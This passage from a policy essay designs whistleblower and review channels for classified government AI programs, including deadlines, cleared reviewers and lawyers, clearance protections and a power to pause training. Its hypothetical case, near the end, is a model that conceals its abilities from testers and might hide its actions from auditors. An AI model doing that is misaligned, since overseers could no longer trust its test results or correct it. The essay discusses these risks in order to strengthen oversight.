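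This objection is strongest when reviewers have to forecast. If staff disagree about whether a program has a 10% or a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, a special inspector general has no better method than they do. The researcher's question is easier because a competent outsider with the model, the logs and a few days could remove the clues, rerun the test and see whether the score rises. Reviewers should settle facts of that kind and state which part of a dispute is a judgment about acceptable risk.

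Hastings-Woodhouse suggests looking for experts at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and at independent groups such as METR, which tests frontier models. These experts would need clearances. In its August 2026 report, the Senate Intelligence Committee supported faster clearances or one-time read-ins for leading AI researchers. The committee wanted their help against foreign misuse of American AI, but a program could admit a reviewer the same way.

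Security officers have a good reason to resist adding reviewers, since each one is another person whom a foreign intelligence service can bribe or hack. These reviewers would be better targets than most because they might see several compartments, would understand what they saw, and would work for a publicly known office. Even people trusted to look for spies can be spies themselves. Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence agent, spied for Moscow on and off for two decades, and the bureau once had him help search for a mole without realizing it was him.

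The risk that reviewers add depends on how many people already have access. If a program has read in 500 people, a dozen reviewers raise the total by 2.4%. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who gave atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, were Manhattan Project scientists rather than overseers, though the project had few overseers to recruit. Reviewers can work on the program's own computers, in its own building, and take away only a written finding. With those limits, the added risk seems worth accepting, especially if POGO is right that some whistleblowers go to the media because lawful channels are weak.

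Hastings-Woodhouse wants the channel to resolve disputes as well as record them. She models it on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's panels and would open the process to contractors. The project's internal auditors could hear the case, a surrogate could speak for a dissenter who wanted to stay anonymous, and the dissenter could appeal.

Congress would also have to protect people who use the channel. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Office of Special Counsel has said it is "untested" whether whistleblower law covers dissent channels. She also cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This would cover the employee who reports a colleague's 10% estimate, if the employee's belief is reasonable, and perhaps even someone who thinks the program is moving too fast. That standard is reasonable for talking to a cleared reviewer,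 who can easily dismiss a weak complaint, but too low for stopping the program.

### Deadlines and named committees

Ganz and Koch want agencies to acknowledge each disclosure and report back to the employee within fixed time limits. They think the expectation that nothing will happen deters people most. They point to the European Union's whistleblowing directive, which allows seven days for the acknowledgment and three months for the answer. Three months would be too slow for a dispute over a model about to go into use, so a classified program would need a much shorter limit for urgent cases.

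A deadline's length matters less than what happens when an official misses it. The pending seven-day limit on security direction is well designed because the employee's duty to wait ends if the official does nothing. The other deadlines could work the same way. For example, if the reviewers have made no finding after 14 days, the complaint could go to Congress without one, and the program head would gain nothing by withholding the logs.

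In 2021 the Senate Intelligence Committee unanimously backed a broader reform, which Irvin McCullough and Kel McClanahan analyzed in the online law journal Just Security. It would have let intelligence staff take protected disclosures to Congress even if the matter was not an urgent concern. An employee could have gone ahead with a disclosure if the agency gave no guidance or too little. Permanent security officers who worked for the inspectors general, not the agency's own security department, would have advised employees on what they could safely hand over.

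At Senator Grassley's request, the committee later agreed to let employees approach any congressional committee with jurisdiction over the subject. POGO's *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* proposes adding similar language to all three urgent concern statutes. This would solve the problem of a Pentagon program that the intelligence committees have never heard of. But "jurisdiction" is a vague guide for a frightened employee, since a dozen committees could claim an interest in a large AI program that uses electricity, imports chips and hires scientists.

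Congress could instead name the committees for each kind of program. Staff of a Pentagon project might take concerns to the armed services and intelligence committees, where designated members of both parties and a cleared technical adviser would already have access. The program could give every employee the list on their first day.

Including a wider group in Congress also guards against abuse, because an official who misuses a model can more easily silence one inspector general than several elected opponents. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a research group's study of how a few people could use advanced AI to seize power, recommends that legislators from all major parties receive information about high-stakes AI that is too sensitive to publish. For a centralized government project, it recommends oversight by legislative committees and courts, and ideally by allied countries. Allied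 oversight would be hard to reconcile with the secrecy of an American military program, but the argument for including both parties is sound.

### A lawyer who can hear the facts

An employee choosing among these routes needs confidential advice. The security officers in the 2021 bill would have advised on secrecy, and Hastings-Woodhouse's surrogate would speak for a dissenter in the proceedings, but neither would be the employee's own lawyer. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch runs, helps company insiders find lawyers, often for free. A lawyer without access to the compartment could give only general advice.

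The government could clear a small group of private lawyers in advance, brief one on the compartment when an employee asks for help, and pay the fees from outside the program's budget. It already clears defense lawyers in espionage trials. The espionage objection applies here too, but a lawyer usually needs to know much less than a technical reviewer. In the researcher's case, the lawyer would need to know who saw which result and when, but not how the model works.

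The lawyers would also need protection. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Mark Zaid, who had helped represent the 2019 complainant. A federal judge blocked the revocation that December with a preliminary order. If a president can revoke a lawyer's clearance for taking an unwelcome client, other cleared lawyers will be more reluctant to take similar clients.

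### A freeze on clearances and an outside judge

Managers can punish a cleared employee quickly by challenging their security clearance. In October 2024, the Department of Defense Inspector General upheld a reprisal complaint at a Navy cyberwarfare unit at Fort Meade, Maryland. The complainant had alleged that an official recommended that they lose their eligibility for classified information. Such a finding can clear someone's name, but it usually comes long after they have been harmed.

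Gitau and colleagues, like Ganz and Koch, would let AI workers obtain a temporary court order once they show reasonable cause to believe that an employer has retaliated. Ganz and Koch add that an appeal should not suspend the order. The Office of Special Counsel can already seek similar relief for federal civil servants by asking the Merit Systems Protection Board to pause a personnel action for 45 days. After *Egan*, a court would probably not read either kind of rule as covering security clearances unless Congress said so.

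Congress could bar an agency from suspending or revoking a whistleblower's clearance while their complaint is pending, unless an official outside the program agrees. A spy who learned they were under investigation could try to hold on to their clearance by filing a safety complaint, and an agency that suspects theft can't leave the suspect with access to its systems while it gathers proof.

A narrower freeze would address most of that concern. The agency could cut off access at once but would have to keep paying the employee, preserve the employee's files and give its reasons to the outside official within three days. If the official found those reasons inadequate, the employee would regain access. This still risks protecting a spy for three days too long, or keeping an honest tester away from the evidence for three days that matter.

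An outside judge would decide retaliation claims. ODNI's *What Are My IC Protections?* describes inspectors general as responsible for enforcing the protections, but they can only recommend a remedy. In testimony to a House task force in September 2025, POGO asked Congress to create independent adjudicators for intelligence and military whistleblowers, let federal employees take retaliation claims to a jury, and overturn *Egan* by statute. The 2021 Senate bill would have made agencies justify clearance decisions with clear and convincing evidence. It would also have let employees sue if someone deliberately exposed their identity.

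FBI whistleblowers can appeal Justice Department decisions on their complaints to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which offers a precedent for a classified AI program. But GAO found the law unclear about when the department's decision becomes final, so the department could not give complainants clear information about their rights. A new law should define when a decision becomes final. It might also send appeals to a different body, since the Board has twice lacked enough members to decide them.

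The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges approve secret surveillance, is a possible alternative. It already has secure premises and judges who handle classified evidence, and a president can't dismiss them. The judges would rule only on whether a manager had retaliated, which avoids most of Justice Blackmun's objection in *Egan*. If the agency head still insisted that the employee was dangerous, the judge could order compensation and leave the clearance decision in place.

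A pending Senate Intelligence Committee bill would help with another kind of reprisal, referring an employee for prosecution. According to the committee's report, an agency's general counsel would have to tell the intelligence committees whenever the agency refers a current or former employee. The committees could then ask whether the employee had recently complained.

### The power to pause

Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff stop a training run if they suspected an extreme and imminent danger. A designated senior colleague would carry out the instruction. While on duty, that colleague would stay away from the model so that it could not persuade them to let the run continue. The employee might have to justify the pause to the project's compliance and risk teams within an hour. If those teams found the threat credible, a senior official and a board of technical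 experts would review it within several more hours, and the board would make the final decision.

She compares this to the cord that any worker at a Toyota factory can pull to stop the production line. Restarting an AI project would be harder, because the staff would first have to convince the board that resuming training was safe.

If 200 people each paused training for one hour a month, the program would lose 200 of about 730 hours, or 27% of its training time. A foreign agent or an employee who opposed the project could also pause training at the worst moment. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges the danger of sabotage and offers an alternative in which staff can only request a pause, and the compliance or risk team must review the request quickly. She prefers to let staff pause training immediately because she thinks control of a model might be lost within hours or even minutes, though she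 calls that scenario speculative.

The power to order an immediate stop is easier to defend for training than for a model already in use. Engineers regularly save a training run's progress, so a pause delays the run by roughly as long as it lasts. With 100,000 chips at an assumed $2 an hour each, an hour's pause costs $200,000 and two weeks cost about $67 million. Misuse would also leave a record, and the program could require anyone who had stopped a run without good reason to get a second signature before stopping another. But if analysts are using a model to track an attack, switching it off could lead to deaths. In that case, a reviewer might cut the model's access to other networks but leave it running.

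The risk of losing ground to a competitor is a harder objection. If a competitor is two months behind, a two-week pause gives up nearly a quarter of the lead, and the competitor may have no such rule. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* acknowledges that safeguards can slow adoption and that a democracy also has to survive foreign competition. A good design would therefore allow long pauses only when reviewers have reproduced a dangerous result. Even then, a pause could lose the lead. But officials gain little from being first with a model that may be deceiving them, and the researcher's evidence is directly relevant to whether this one is.

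### Counting complaints

Ganz and Koch want the authorities that receive complaints to publish anonymous figures on how many arrive, how they end and how long they take. But if a secret program with 40 staff reported one complaint, its managers could probably guess who had made it, and the published figure would confirm that the program existed.

The government could publish one annual total of complaints for all its classified AI work and give the congressional committees the figures for each program. The time taken to process complaints would be more informative than the total. If half of them took longer than the 14-day limit, Congress would know that the channel was failing even if it could not see the cases.

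### What a president could order and what needs a law

President Trump could create much of this channel by adding to the June memorandum on national security AI. The Super Intelligence Force could recommend it before its 120-day planning period ends in February 2027.

| Part of the channel | Could a president order it? | What a statute would add |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared technical reviewers | Yes | An office that a president could not abolish by order |
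| Deadlines | Yes | A right to proceed when officials miss them |
| Access to named committees | Yes, by giving permission | A right that outlasts the permission |
| Cleared lawyers | Yes | Limits on removing lawyers for their choice of client |
| Clearance freeze | Yes | Enforcement against an agency that ignores it |
| Outside judge | Only a panel inside the executive branch | Power for a court to hear the claim |
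| Pause during review | Yes | Limits on spending while a pause lasts |
| Published counts | Yes | A duty to publish unwelcome figures |

Creating the channel by executive order would be quicker than passing a law, and it would avoid a dispute over whether Congress may control the President's secrets. The current rules for intelligence staff began with President Obama's 2012 directive. But the next president can revoke an order in a day, as President Trump did in January 2025 with President Biden's order requiring companies to share safety test results. A president may also depart from an executive order without amending it, according to a Justice Department legal opinion that Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed in 2007. The staff of a classified program might never learn that this had happened.

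A president's lawyers would challenge a statute on constitutional grounds, arguing that the commander in chief decides who sees military secrets and when a weapon is ready. They would also argue that voters can hold a president, but not a board of scientists, responsible for those choices. This democratic objection is serious, because a board that could stop a military program for months would hold great power and its members might be wrong.

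Congress has its own constitutional powers in this area, including making rules for the armed forces and deciding what the government may spend money on. Hastings-Woodhouse wants an act of Congress to give her board binding authority over the training and internal use of the largest models, but not over strategy. Its members would be civilian technical experts, appointed as members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board are. That board can only make recommendations, so hers would be much more powerful.

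Congress could not give a committee the power to order a model switched off, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress may not overrule an executive decision without passing a law. Fixed terms might not protect the board's members from dismissal, since an appeals court has upheld Trump's removal of a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board.

A compromise would let the President override a pause by giving written reasons, and would require notice to the named committees within two days. The board would lose its final authority, and Hastings-Woodhouse would probably think the compromise too weak. But it is more likely to survive in court, and it would prevent officials from continuing without anyone taking responsibility. Congress could reserve a ban on spending for the most serious cases, such as using a model after reviewers had confirmed that it deceived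 its testers.

Forethought argues that the government would probably design its own AI project during a crisis, when officials turn to existing plans. It therefore wants someone to write a template in advance that includes mandatory outside audits and oversight that works under classification. Congress could enact parts of the template through the annual defense and intelligence bills. If the bill didn't name a program, it could pass before anyone had to acknowledge that one existed.

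### The researcher's case, day by day

Suppose the NSA researcher files a complaint with the intelligence community's inspector general on day 0, and the program's leaders plan to start using the model on day 2. The middle column of the table shows what would happen under present law if officials were slow but met every deadline. The right-hand column assumes that Congress has enacted the design described above, including a 14-day limit on review. The dates in that column are assumptions that illustrate how the parts of the design would work together.

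| Day | Present law | Proposed design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The researcher files. Nothing requires the program to wait. | The researcher files with a technical reviewer and requests a pause. The program must preserve its logs. |
| 1 | No change | The board hears both sides and extends the pause to day 14. A cleared lawyer meets the researcher. |
| 2 | Analysts start using the model. | The model stays out of use. |
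| 7 | No change | The researcher may contact the named committees, with or without security direction. |
| 10 | The inspector general looks for someone who understands the test. | Reviewers run the test with and without the clues. |
| 14 | The inspector general can't tell whether the complaint is credible. | Reviewers report that they have reproduced the result. The board extends the pause. |
| 15 | The researcher asks to go to the committees and waits for security direction. | The finding and the logs reach the committees. |
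| 30 | The agency suspends the researcher's clearance. | The agency tries to do the same and must give its reasons to an outside official. |
| 33 | The suspension continues, with no right of appeal. | The official finds the reasons inadequate and restores access. |
| 200 | The researcher may still be waiting, as the 2025 complainant was after a similar time. | A judge has ruled on the retaliation claim. |
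| 935 | The clearance dispute ends, if every stage takes its full time. | No dispute remains. |

The outcomes first differ on day 2, before anyone has decided who is right. The researcher bears the burden of delay under present law, but the proposed design shifts it to the program for up to two weeks.

Present law can work much better than the middle column suggests. If the inspector general had a good technical adviser and the Director of National Intelligence cooperated, the committees would have the complaint by day 21, after analysts had used the model for 19 days. Those 19 days would probably do little harm if the model only summarized documents on an isolated computer, but if it were connected to military networks, all the harm might be done by then.

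The proposed design could also fail if, by day 10, the model recognizes the reviewers' version of the test and hides its abilities again. The reviewers would then report that they could not reproduce the result, the researcher would look mistaken, and the board would probably let the program proceed. Reviewers could reduce this risk by keeping their methods from the program's staff and by examining the model's internal workings as well as its answers, but no current method reliably detects a model that is concealing something.

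The board could also accept the finding and approve the model anyway, perhaps with its network access cut. That would be legitimate, even if the researcher thought it reckless. Or the President could override the pause on day 15 because of a military emergency, and the committees could read the notice and do nothing. The design would then have produced a competent hearing and a record of who took the risk, but not a safer decision.

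The surrogate probably could not keep the researcher anonymous in a small team, so the freeze and the outside judge would have to protect the researcher instead. These protections would not stop colleagues from avoiding the researcher or a director from choosing someone else for the next project.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards on the way to seizing power, though it thinks some would be hard for a leader to remove alone. A president could also undermine this channel by dismissing the special inspector general, leaving board seats empty or moving the program to an agency the statute did not mention. Congress could guard against a change of agency by covering any federal project above a certain amount of computing power, whichever agency ran it.

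The channel also needs people in the program who notice problems. Forethought expects AI systems to replace many of the officials who might now refuse an improper order. If they also replaced the testers, there might be nobody to rerun a suspicious test. Forethought proposes that the government keep full logs of its AI use and that software alert oversight bodies to suspicious behavior. For a model like the researcher's, a separate system would have to write those alerts, since a model that hides its abilities from testers might also hide its actions from auditors.
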